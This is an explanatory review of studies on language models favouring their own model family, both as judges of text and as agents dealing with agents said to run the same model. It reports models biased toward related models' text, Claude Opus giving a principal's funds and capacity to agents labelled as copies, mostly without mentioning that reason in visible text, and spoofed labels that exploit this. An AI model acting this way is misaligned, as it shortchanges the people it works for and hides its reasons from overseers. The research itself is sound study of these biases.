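The family effect averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Differences in answer quality don't seem to explain it. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and adjusting for those verdicts left the effect almost unchanged. But its size depended on the choice of judges, and it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

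The judges also reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order changed. Those pairs count as ties, so they hide any family preference the judges may have had. On the remaining pairs, the average difference was 21 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because judges that reversed less often, especially Qwen, contribute more of the remaining pairs.

The test may not have excluded self-preference. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own answers, but they don't say which of the two model sizes in each family wrote them. The main run used the larger models as judges. In a repeat run on a third of the prompts, the smaller models judged the same answers, and the result was similar, at 6.6 points. If every answer came from one of the two sizes, judges scored their own model's text in at least one of these runs. The similar results would then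 suggest that judges favour their own model's text little more than a related model's.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues points the same way. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families placed them. That figure mixes a judge's own answer with its relative's, and Ansari and colleagues don't separate the two. They also report, however, that judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did, and the two figures together allow a rough separation. Let s be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, compared with the six judges from other families, and f the number by which it raises its relative's. Then

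(s + f)/2 = 1.27 and s − f/7 = 1.22.

The term f/7 appears because one of the seven other judges is the relative. Solving gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16, so a judge favoured its relative's answer about five-sixths as much as its own. This assumes that both averages weight every answer equally. The study had only two models from each developer, so the result could differ for more distant relatives.

*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a family effect in answers so short that style could hardly matter. Five models filled the gap in each of 3,800 German medical exam questions with a single word or short term, and nine models marked the answers right or wrong. In five of six pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge passed the related model's answers more often than unrelated judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The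 difference was 6.6 points when GPT-5.4 Mini judged GPT-5 Nano and 11.5 points when Gemma 3 4B judged the larger Gemma 3 27B. In the sixth pairing, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less often than unrelated judges did, by 6.2 points.

Those figures include each judge's general leniency, which could account for Gemma 3 4B's high figure. It was the least accurate of the nine judges, matching the physicians' consensus on only 69% of answers. Subtracting its leniency towards unrelated models would show how much it favours models from its own family.

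*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect in a stricter analysis of three models that had answered the same questions. The analysis controlled for human scores and for how judges from other families rated each model's answers. The remaining preference was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, no more than chance would produce. So the family effect, like self-preference, appears in some sets of models and not in others.

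Familiar wording could explain much of the preference for related models where it does appear. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge predicted the answers it compared. Judges typically gave a token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in other answers. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before they adjusted for this predictability, and by about 12% afterwards. The comparison doesn't prove that predictable wording causes the preference, because a judge may find a text both predictable and good for some third reason. It also used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

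### Favour passed on through training

Models can also become related without sharing a developer. Many developers train models on text that another company's model wrote, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies how this relationship can bias a judge. It calls the older model the generator and the new one the student. Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. The judge may be the generator itself, another model in its family, or a model descended from it through further training.

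Li and colleagues' main experiment covers the simplest case, in which the model that generates the training data (the generator) is also the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the students, on each set of answers. They started from versions without chat training because the chat training data might already have contained other models' output. The generators then judged their students against each other in pairs on two benchmarks.

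For each student, Li and colleagues calculated

(win rate from its own generator − average win rate from the two judges) ÷ average win rate from the two judges,

and averaged the result over the two students in a pair. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's student does 20% better with its own generator. Gemini's student does too, and the leakage score is 20%.

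| Generators, also acting as judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B students | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The difference in the students' ability doesn't affect these scores much, because both judges see the same answers. But when two students compete directly, every vote for one also counts against the other, so a score reflects a single gap between the two judges and doesn't identify which judge is responsible. Gemini is in both high-scoring pairs and may account for most of the effect. GPT-4o and Llama may favour their own students very little, or their preferences may be so similar that each favours the other's student just as much.

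Leakage increased with the share of the generator's text in the training data and was strongest in the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features such as format. They also report that judges had trouble recognising their students' text. A judge can therefore favour a student's text without recognising it, so familiar wording seems a better explanation than self-recognition.

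This makes relatedness hard to check. A supplier might write its valve proposal with a small model that its software vendor trained on A's output. The vendor's name would not reveal the connection to A, and few developers disclose their training data.

### Shared mistakes

Unrelated models can still resemble each other in what they get right and wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance from multiple-choice answers and asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

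similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each question has five options and two models each give the right one a probability of 60% on average. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on the right option with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40. If they agree with probability 0.55, their similarity is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely.

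Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult multiple-choice questions that can also be answered without seeing the options. Nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

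Goel and colleagues compare this preference to human recruiters favouring candidates like themselves. But the judges had no answer key, so mistakes shared by the judge and the model could produce the same pattern, as they can with self-preference. The results are also correlations, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

The preference may become less specific to model families as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. In the stronger bands, the models' mistakes were more alike. A strong judge might therefore accept an unrelated strong model's errors almost as readily as a related model's, and using a judge from another developer would be less of a safeguard.

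### The shared taste for machine text

The best-known evidence that models favour text written by other developers' models comes from *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), whose data Żatuchin later reanalysed. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between a human description and a model's description, with each pair shown in both orders. Human participants also chose between the human descriptions and those written by the two GPT models.

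For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human-written one 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 36% for people. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, compared with 29% for people.

The two descriptions of a product drew on the same facts, so the gap probably concerns presentation more than content. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since people may have preferred human descriptions for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. But a firm that delegates a choice usually wants the one it would have made itself, and by that standard these models lean towards machine text.

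More recent work also suggests that models from different developers have similar preferences. Żatuchin reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) derived rules describing how search engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude choose which web pages to use. Between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three.

### Whether the taste includes a premium for one's own text

Every model in Laurito and colleagues' data both wrote descriptions and chose between them, so researchers can also use the data to test whether a model favours its own descriptions more than the models' shared taste predicts. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and calculated this own-model premium for each type of item.

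| Items | Own model's text chosen over human text | Other models' text chosen over human text | Premium | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points and a one-sided upper bound of about 4 points. In the shuffling test, 17 of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large. A true premium of 5 points would have been detected 97% of the time, but the data can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. Either would be small compared with the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

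Żatuchin argues against treating all 21,828 choices as independent, which would have made the pooled premium look highly significant, because results varied far more between combinations of writer and judge than independence would allow. GPT-3.5, for example, chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs of the same test, as the number of invalid replies rose from 22 to 142.

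Order effects can also distort a single comparison. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to choose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than other models' descriptions. But its choice depended on position in 72% of the pairs containing its own text, compared with 26% of the other pairs, which pulled its result towards 50%. Among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions by 1.9 points.

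The reanalysis covers only five models, all released by 2024, with one description per item from each. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a developer. They chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected, but one pair is too little evidence to judge whether models favour text from related models. Żatuchin declares a business interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and whether one text can appeal to all models matters to that business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check his calculations.

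These results are consistent with the much clearer premium in the medical study, which used newer models and had judges rank eight machine-written answers against each other. A general preference for machine text could not favour any of the eight over the others, so smaller preferences could change the order. In Laurito and colleagues' data, the judges always chose between machine text and human text. The pump maker's judge might therefore show mainly the general preference for machine text while some suppliers still write their own proposals, and mainly own-model and family preferences once they all use models.

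### Why another matrix gives a larger premium

Żatuchin applied the same calculation to an experiment in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and got a premium of 0.148, almost eight times as large. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each answered questions with two passages as context, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by one of the four models. The experiment measured how strongly the answers leaned towards the model-written passage. With only four models there are 24 ways to shuffle the judges, and the observed arrangement gave the largest premium, so p is 1/24, or 0.042.

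Models' preference for their own passages seems to be partly a preference for their model family. The average leaning was 0.595 towards a model's own passages, 0.555 towards a relative's and 0.393 towards an unrelated model's. Compared with unrelated models' passages, own passages scored 0.20 higher and relatives' passages 0.16 higher. The data include only two families, and the family difference on its own could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

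The experiment also can't separate a model's preference for its own writing from its preference for its own answer. A model that writes a passage to help answer a question will usually put its own answer in it, so it may follow that passage over a retrieved one that disagrees just because it would have given that answer anyway. Related models trained on similar data would often give the same answer, which could explain why their passages did nearly as well. A cleaner test would offer two passages that give the same answer, one written by the model and one by another model.

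## How agents treat agents said to run the same model

The pump maker's agent decides whether to believe what the supplier's agent claims, how much to concede and when to end the negotiation. Researchers test these decisions separately, because a model's preference for familiar prose when grading text reveals little about them.

The usual experiment holds the other agent's behaviour fixed and changes only which model it is said to run. Suppose a tester runs the valve negotiation 200 times with the same scripted messages from the supplier's agent. The pump maker's agent runs model A. For 100 runs, the tester writes in its instructions that the supplier's agent also runs A, and for the other 100, that the supplier's agent runs model B. If the pump maker's agent accepts an unchecked delivery date in 60 of the first 100 runs and 45 of the other 100, changing the stated model makes a difference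 of 15 percentage points.

That difference could mean that the agent trusts copies more than usual, or that it trusts B less than usual. A third set of runs that names no model separates the two:

label gap = (same model − no label) + (no label − other model).

If the agent accepts the date in 50 of 100 runs without a label, 10 of the 15 points come from favouring copies and 5 from penalising outsiders. Only the favouring of copies makes the agent more lenient with its copy than the pump maker would expect.

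### Agreeing with peers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested all three conditions on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine sets of multiple-choice questions on science, logic and the lengths of lines. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, with answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The participants were text that the researchers had written, so they behaved identically whatever their label. The researchers measured conformity, which is how often the model gave up its right answer for the participants' wrong one.

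In the family version, the system prompt identified the model's family and labelled some participants "models like you" and others GPT models. Another version divided the participants into AI systems and humans, and a third into Group Blue and Group Green. When the participants had no labels, the models conformed on 13.3% of questions.

| Labels in use | Conformity when peers share the model's label | Conformity when peers have the other label |
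|---|---|---|
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The rise for peers from the same family was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. Llama 3.2 3B accounts for the weak result. Without labels, it conformed on 40.8% of questions, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and every label lowered its rate. When it is excluded, the rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.002). Excluding such an unusual model is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker because it depends on that exclusion.

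The fall for GPT peers was significant with all 12 models included (p = 0.007), and it makes up about two-thirds of the 9.5-point gap between the two labels. So these models mainly discounted outsiders, and gave their own family only a small bonus. Since GPT was the only outside family, some of the discount could be distrust of GPT in particular. But the meaningless colour labels produced an even larger discount, so models can discount outsiders that have no bad reputation.

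Most of the effect disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7%. Averaged over the three kinds of label, conformity was 8.1% when peers shared the model's label and 5.6% when they didn't. The gap between these two rates shrank from 9.1 points to 2.4, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels.

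These questions are easy to check, however, because each has one right answer and the model had already found it. Reasoning may help less when an agent has to decide how generous to be.

### Giving up resources

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models behave as if other models' welfare matters, for example by comforting them or giving something up for them. The five models were Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each acted in seven settings and also played the agent on the receiving end. The tested agent could always see the name of the other agent's model.

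On average across the settings, Claude and Gemini models showed more regard for their own families than for others, and Grok models showed less for their own. The largest of these differences was 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard in 48% of cases when the other agent was a Claude model and 36% when it wasn't.

Gemini's preference came mainly from two settings in which things were going badly for the other agent. When an automated reviewer insulted a coding agent under Gemini's supervision, Gemini comforted that agent in 85% of runs if it was another Gemini and in 35% on average if it was a different model. Part of this gap may reflect how Gemini behaves when insulted, because Claude, GPT and Kimi also comforted Gemini at least as often as they comforted any other model. Comforting an agent also takes little effort, so the pump maker can't infer much from it about whether an agent would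 give away money.

Three of the settings involved competition for a resource. In each, the tested agent held just enough for its own work, and the other agent could do nothing, or almost nothing, unless it received a share:

- Computing time: the tested agent had six jobs of about 18 minutes in a queue that would close just after they finished. The other agent had six three-minute jobs stuck behind them.
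- Test capacity: the tested agent had 48,000 units of capacity, enough for its six batches of software tests. The other agent needed 12,000 units for all twelve of its own.
- Purchasing funds: the tested agent had $12,382 to buy six items costing $12,245. The other agent, which bought for the same department, needed $1,987 for eight items, so helping it meant giving up at least one of the six.

For the first setting, the table shows the share of its jobs that the tested agent gave up. For the other two, it shows the share of sessions in which the agent gave capacity or funds. Each pair of figures compares a recipient running the same model with the average for recipients running the other four models.

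| Tested agent | Computing time: same / others | Test capacity: same / others | Purchasing funds: same / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.5% / 17.7% | 75% / 26% | 45% / 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% / 21.7% | 100% / 94% | 0% / 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% / 17.3% | 90% / 85% | 15% / 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.7% / 41.4% | 50% / 98% | 0% / 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9% / 18.5% | 100% / 98% | 8% / 3% |

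Only Opus clearly favoured its own model. The result for test capacity is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), and Opus gave it to another Opus in 27 of 40 further sessions. The evidence for purchasing funds is weaker (p = 0.045, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but in a rerun Opus again gave them to another Opus in 26 of 40 sessions. The difference in computing time is small enough to be due to chance. GPT, Gemini and Kimi gave test capacity to almost everyone, so any preference would have been hard to detect.

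Grok's figures are harder to interpret because it rarely asked for help. In the computing setting, it asked in only 23% of runs when it needed help, while the other models asked in 86% to 100%. Most models therefore gave Grok little. We can roughly allow for this by predicting each result from how often the tested agent gives overall and how often the recipient receives something overall. For test capacity, Grok gave in 88% of sessions, Grok recipients received something in 63%, and the average over all pairings was 80.6%. The predicted figure for Grok with another Grok is therefore 88 + 63 − 80.6, or about 70%, and the actual figure was 50%. With only 20 sessions, that isn't strong evidence that Grok is biased against its own model. For Opus, the same calculation gives 48%, and the actual figure was 75%.

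Across all five models, agents did not generally treat their own model better. Cassel and colleagues compared the five same-model pairings with the rest, using a shuffling test like Żatuchin's for judges. On average, agents gave copies of themselves less computing time (16.3% against 23.3%) and slightly more test capacity (83.0% against 80.0%) and purchasing funds (13.5% against 11.5%), but none of these differences was significant. Agents offered to help a struggling peer with a proof in 20.0% of runs when the peer ran the same model and 6.8% when it didn't. This was the only one of seven such differences that was significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.017), and it was not significant afterwards (p = 0.12).

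Another result did not replicate. When Opus monitored a conversation in which one agent abused another, it intervened 85.0% of the time if the victim was also named Opus and 63.3% of the time otherwise. In a separate run with twice as many episodes per label, the difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 11.9.

### Separating the label from the model

A live Opus recipient may ask for money more persuasively than a GPT one, so the table above mixes the effects of name and behaviour. To separate them, Cassel and colleagues repeated the purchasing test with some false labels. The tested agent was always Opus. The other agent ran either Opus or GPT-5.5, and the tested agent saw it under either name. The other agent always saw its own true name, so a false label could not change how it introduced itself. The table below shows how often the tested agent handed over the money,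 in 80 sessions per cell.

| Other agent's actual model | Shown as Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

The label raised the rate from 20.6% to 55.0%, while the actual model made almost no difference. This is the best evidence so far that an agent will give up part of its own task because of a stated identity. Opus showed this favouritism even at very high reasoning effort, so reasoning does not always remove it, although it did in the conformity test.

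The test has no condition without labels, so it can't show how much of the gap is a bonus for Opus and how much is a penalty for GPT. In the original purchasing test, Opus gave to another Opus in 45% of sessions, to Kimi in 35%, to Gemini in 30%, to GPT in 15% and to Grok in 5%. The rate for Kimi was not far below the rate for Opus, so a label swap between those two might have produced a much smaller gap.

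The setting also made generosity easy to justify. Both agents bought for the same department, and giving away $1,987 let the other agent buy eight items while the tested agent went without one. An agent could reasonably conclude that the department would want it to share, or that it should finish its own list. The recipient's label seems to have influenced which conclusion Opus reached. When the recipient was shown as Claude, Opus justified giving as the efficient choice in 76% of sessions. When it kept the money from a recipient with another label, it usually explained that it had to focus on its own task. The pump maker and the supplier don't share a department, so an agent that gave the supplier money could not justify it by pointing to a shared budget.

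In the test-capacity setting, Cassel and colleagues also varied the description of Opus's role. Opus almost always gave when told that it was responsible for all agents' outcomes, and almost never gave when told that its aim was to get its own service's work done. The recipient's identity mattered most when the description was minimal. A clear instruction to get the best price might therefore prevent most favouritism, although nobody has tested this with the valve problem.

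### What agents say about their reasons

In most sessions, the favouritism would be hard to detect from what Opus wrote. Cassel and colleagues examined 510 transcripts in which Opus dealt with another Claude model. A judge found that Opus admitted to being influenced by the other agent's identity in 10.2% and denied it in 2.7%. In 70.6%, Opus did not mention the identity. The researchers had only summaries of Opus's reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions.

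In the 40 repeat sessions on test capacity, Opus mentioned model identity in its reasoning in 21 sessions, but in its visible text in only one. In 14 of the 40, it gave identity as a reason for sharing, and in one of these it reasoned that both sides were effectively itself. In the repeat of the purchasing test, it also saw "no real competition" between copies. But when one recipient in the test-capacity sessions argued that they were the same model and should pool their capacity, Opus refused because it thought such arguments blur the two agents' roles.

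This analysis used a method from *Value Leakage*, by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026). According to Cassel and colleagues, that paper also found that labels influence models' judgements and that models often don't mention the influence. It also found that Claude models favour their developer, Anthropic. This makes the purchasing test harder to interpret, because "Claude Opus 4.8" is both the tested agent's own name and the name of an Anthropic product. Opus could favour the label because it identifies with it or because it thinks well of Anthropic's products.

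A test could distinguish the two by falsely telling Opus that it is GPT-5.5 and checking which label it then favours. Lehr and colleagues did this with other models in word-matching experiments, and the preference followed the assigned name.

### Labels that carry no information

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assigned false identities to whole groups. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families into two games. In Leader Election, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they repeatedly voted on whom to remove, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. The agents succeeded or failed together, and none gained anything from supporting its own family. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two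 others of its choice.

The researchers then looked for groups of agents that influenced each other. For every pair of agents i and j, they calculated

w(i → j) = times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent ÷ times i wrote to j.

If an agent writes to another in ten rounds and the recipient adopts the sender's vote in the following round seven times, w is 0.7. The researchers compared this rate within and between families. They also sorted the agents into clusters by number of matches and measured how well the clusters fitted the labels. A score of 0 means the clusters are unrelated to the labels, and 1 means they coincide.

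| Family labels shown to the agents | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The agents split along family lines when the labels were true. When the labels were shuffled, so that the announced family did not match the model that was running, the agents split along the false lines. They also split by label when colours replaced the family names. Agents from the same family did not cluster when there were no labels. So the agents seem to have reacted to the labels and not to anything familiar in each other's writing.

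Del Giudice and colleagues report that groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% without labels.

These games may exaggerate the effect of labels, because any candidate makes as good a leader as any other and an agent has almost nothing else on which to base its vote. But the researchers report the same kind of split when groups answered difficult science questions, which have right answers. Even so, the pump maker's agent would have prices and delivery dates to consider, and these could outweigh a label.

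A label may also matter less when acting on it costs the agent something. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In the costless version, the agent could not keep any points. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Favouritism was the number of points for the agent's own group minus the number for the other group, and the label effect was

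favouritism with labels shown − favouritism with labels hidden.

Twelve models showed a substantial label effect in the version of the task where agents gave up nothing by being generous. Their median effect was about 6 points in that version and about 2 points in the version where generosity required a sacrifice. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the effect fell from 9.6 to 2.3 points. Chen concludes that the large effects in earlier work come mostly from tasks in which agents give up nothing by being generous.

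Part of this fall, however, occurs because an agent that keeps seven points has only three to give away, so its favouritism can't exceed 3. In one set of runs, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. If it had no favourite when the labels were hidden, it gave about 4.3 points to its own group and 1.7 to the other. Its own group therefore got about 72% of what it gave away, compared with about 81% in the main costless test. The cost greatly reduced how much the favoured group gained, but it seems to have made this model only slightly fairer with the points it gave.

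Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, barely responded to the labels in either version. They split the points evenly when giving was free, and their label effects were between −0.1 and 0.4 when it was not. This doesn't prove that newer models have no same-model favouritism, because Chen's groups had nothing to do with model families. Unlike an arbitrary colour, a model name might give an agent reason to expect something of another agent. Chen also did not test Opus 4.8, which favoured its own model at a cost in the purchasing test.

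When giving meant giving something up, the agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do than by the label. Before the test, they played ten rounds and saw who gave points to whom. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which extended to strangers with the same label. When Chen wrote a false history in which everyone shared equally, favouritism fell to nearly zero. When the false history showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models did the same.

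A pump maker that gives its agent a record of past negotiations might therefore create favouritism unintentionally. If the record shows agents of model A being lenient with one another, the agent may treat this as normal. The record would also help the agent judge others individually. When Chen showed the models a stingy member of their own group and a generous member of the other, eleven of the fifteen favoured the generous one.

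### Possible explanations

Soffer and colleagues think that models learned favouritism from human writing, which contains many examples of people trusting their own group and distrusting outsiders. In an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), people accepted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. The models show a similar pattern, though sharing a group raises their acceptance much less. Imitation would also explain why meaningless colour labels produce favouritism. Soffer and colleagues also cite evidence that models favour in-groups before they are trained as assistants.

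But imitation alone doesn't explain the differences between models. All the models in these studies learned from large amounts of human text, yet only Opus clearly favoured its own model with resources, while Grok leaned the other way. Later training must strengthen this favouritism in some models and weaken or reverse it in others. If the models were only imitating people, they would also discount human participants as outsiders, but they did not do so significantly. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to respect human input may prevent this discount, or that models may assume unlabelled participants are human.

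Favouring a copy could also be reasonable. Cassel and colleagues note that a model may have better grounds for trusting an agent that reasons as it does. If Opus would keep a promise to spend the money as agreed, it can expect another Opus to do the same. Opus made similar arguments in some of its reasoning.

Trust explains the conformity test poorly. Goel and colleagues found that models in the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement from a related model is weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated one. A model that judged the evidence properly should have given GPT peers more weight, but the models gave them less. Trust can't explain the effect of colours either. In the purchasing test, Opus expected about the same ability from another Opus and from GPT-5.5, rating both about 75 out of 100, but shared with Opus far more often. Trust in a copy's honesty could still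 have played a part there, since the ratings covered only ability.

A third possibility is that the models treat the label as a hint about what the tester wants. In ordinary conversation, people mention things because they are relevant, so a model whose instructions say that some participants are "models like you" may infer that it should take this into account. The test-capacity setting may have given the same impression by naming both agents' models at the start of every turn and again in the status reports and message headers.

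Chen's results support this account for the task in which the agent had nothing to lose. The instructions included a sentence saying that the agent would receive nothing either way. When Chen removed only that sentence, the share of replies from GPT-4.1 mini that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. Replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect to its maximum on two models. Because small changes in wording altered the effect so much, it looks more like a response to the prompt than stable favouritism.

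Different models responded differently to the same prompts, which is evidence against this explanation. Opus shared funds with agents said to run the same model under instructions that never mentioned groups or cooperation, while GPT-5.5 almost never shared funds with anybody. However, models may interpret the same hint differently. Opus mentioned being in a test in very few transcripts, but a model can respond to a hint without suspecting a test.

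Imitation and response to the prompt together explain the results with arbitrary labels fairly well, without any need for trust. Trust and a sense of shared purpose remain plausible explanations for Opus's behaviour in the resource settings because Opus gave them as reasons, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. For the pump maker, clearer instructions should reduce the favouritism if it is a response to the prompt. If it rests on trust, the agent might keep it despite clear instructions and regard it as a sensible way to get a good deal.

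### When nobody announces the identity

In every favouritism test described here, the prompt or the surrounding system identified the other agent. The results therefore measure how an agent responds to a label, and they don't show that it would recognise an unlabelled copy of itself and respond the same way. Two agents that exchange messages without such labels might never form a belief about which model the other runs.

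The limited evidence suggests that recognition adds little. In the games of Del Giudice and colleagues, agents did not cluster by their real model family when labels were absent. In the purchasing test, Opus gave less often to a falsely labelled Opus than to a correctly labelled GPT-5.5, so it did not favour the copy on the basis of its messages. The second result is weaker evidence because the false label may have overridden whatever Opus noticed.

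Without labels, the effect would depend on how often an agent correctly guesses that it has met a copy. In the earlier example of weak recognition, a model claimed texts by copies 8 percentage points more often than texts by others. The label in the purchasing test raised giving by about 34 points. If a guess had the same effect as the label, copies would receive money only about 3 points more often than other agents (0.08 × 34). A guess would probably have less effect than a statement in the instructions, so even 3 points may be too high.

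But real agents will sometimes have labels. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that model names can reach agents through system prompts, agent names and message headers. Agents can also introduce themselves, truthfully or not. Opus gave money to GPT-5.5 in 51.3% of sessions when GPT-5.5 was labelled Opus, nearly as often as it gave money to a real Opus. A supplier whose agent runs model B could therefore gain by having it claim to run A, since agents that do run A might favour it as a copy.

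Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but recording them in the system that coordinates the agents. This is easy within one company, which controls what all its agents see. The pump maker can remove the supplier's model name from its own agent's instructions, but it would also have to filter incoming messages, because the supplier's agent can name its model in its first line.

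## What biased choices cost a principal

A biased choice can cost the pump maker money even if no agent is trying to favour another. A supplier might have a model write its valve proposal, and weeks later the pump maker's agent, which runs the same model, compares that proposal with others. The two instances never exchange a message, but if the agent finds the proposal's wording more convincing than it should, the pump maker may buy from the wrong supplier. The closest real case researchers have studied is hiring, where applicants use models to write their applications and employers use models to screen them.

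### Résumés written by the screening model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. Nine models each read the rest of a résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of lengths in the middle half of the human summaries. Each model then acted as the screener. It was shown its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, in random order, and chose the one it judged stronger.

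The candidate's qualifications were the same in both versions, but one could still be better written. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining advantage of the screener's own summary, their measure is

bias = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β),

which is the probability of choosing its own summary minus the probability of choosing the other. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, so it would choose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a bias of 82 points. Six of the nine models had a bias between 67 and 82 points. The three smallest had much less, and Llama 3.2 1B had none. Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries, and report that the three models they checked this way kept choosing their own even where people thought the human summary was better.

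Some of this preference may have been reasonable. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, but the screener saw only the summaries. In one example, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. A recruiter who saw only these summaries might well choose GPT-4o's. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with models that only polished the human summary and were told not to add or remove facts. By their formula, the bias fell from 82 to 49 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 69 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 64 for DeepSeek-V3. The extra facts explain part of the original result, but most of it remains.

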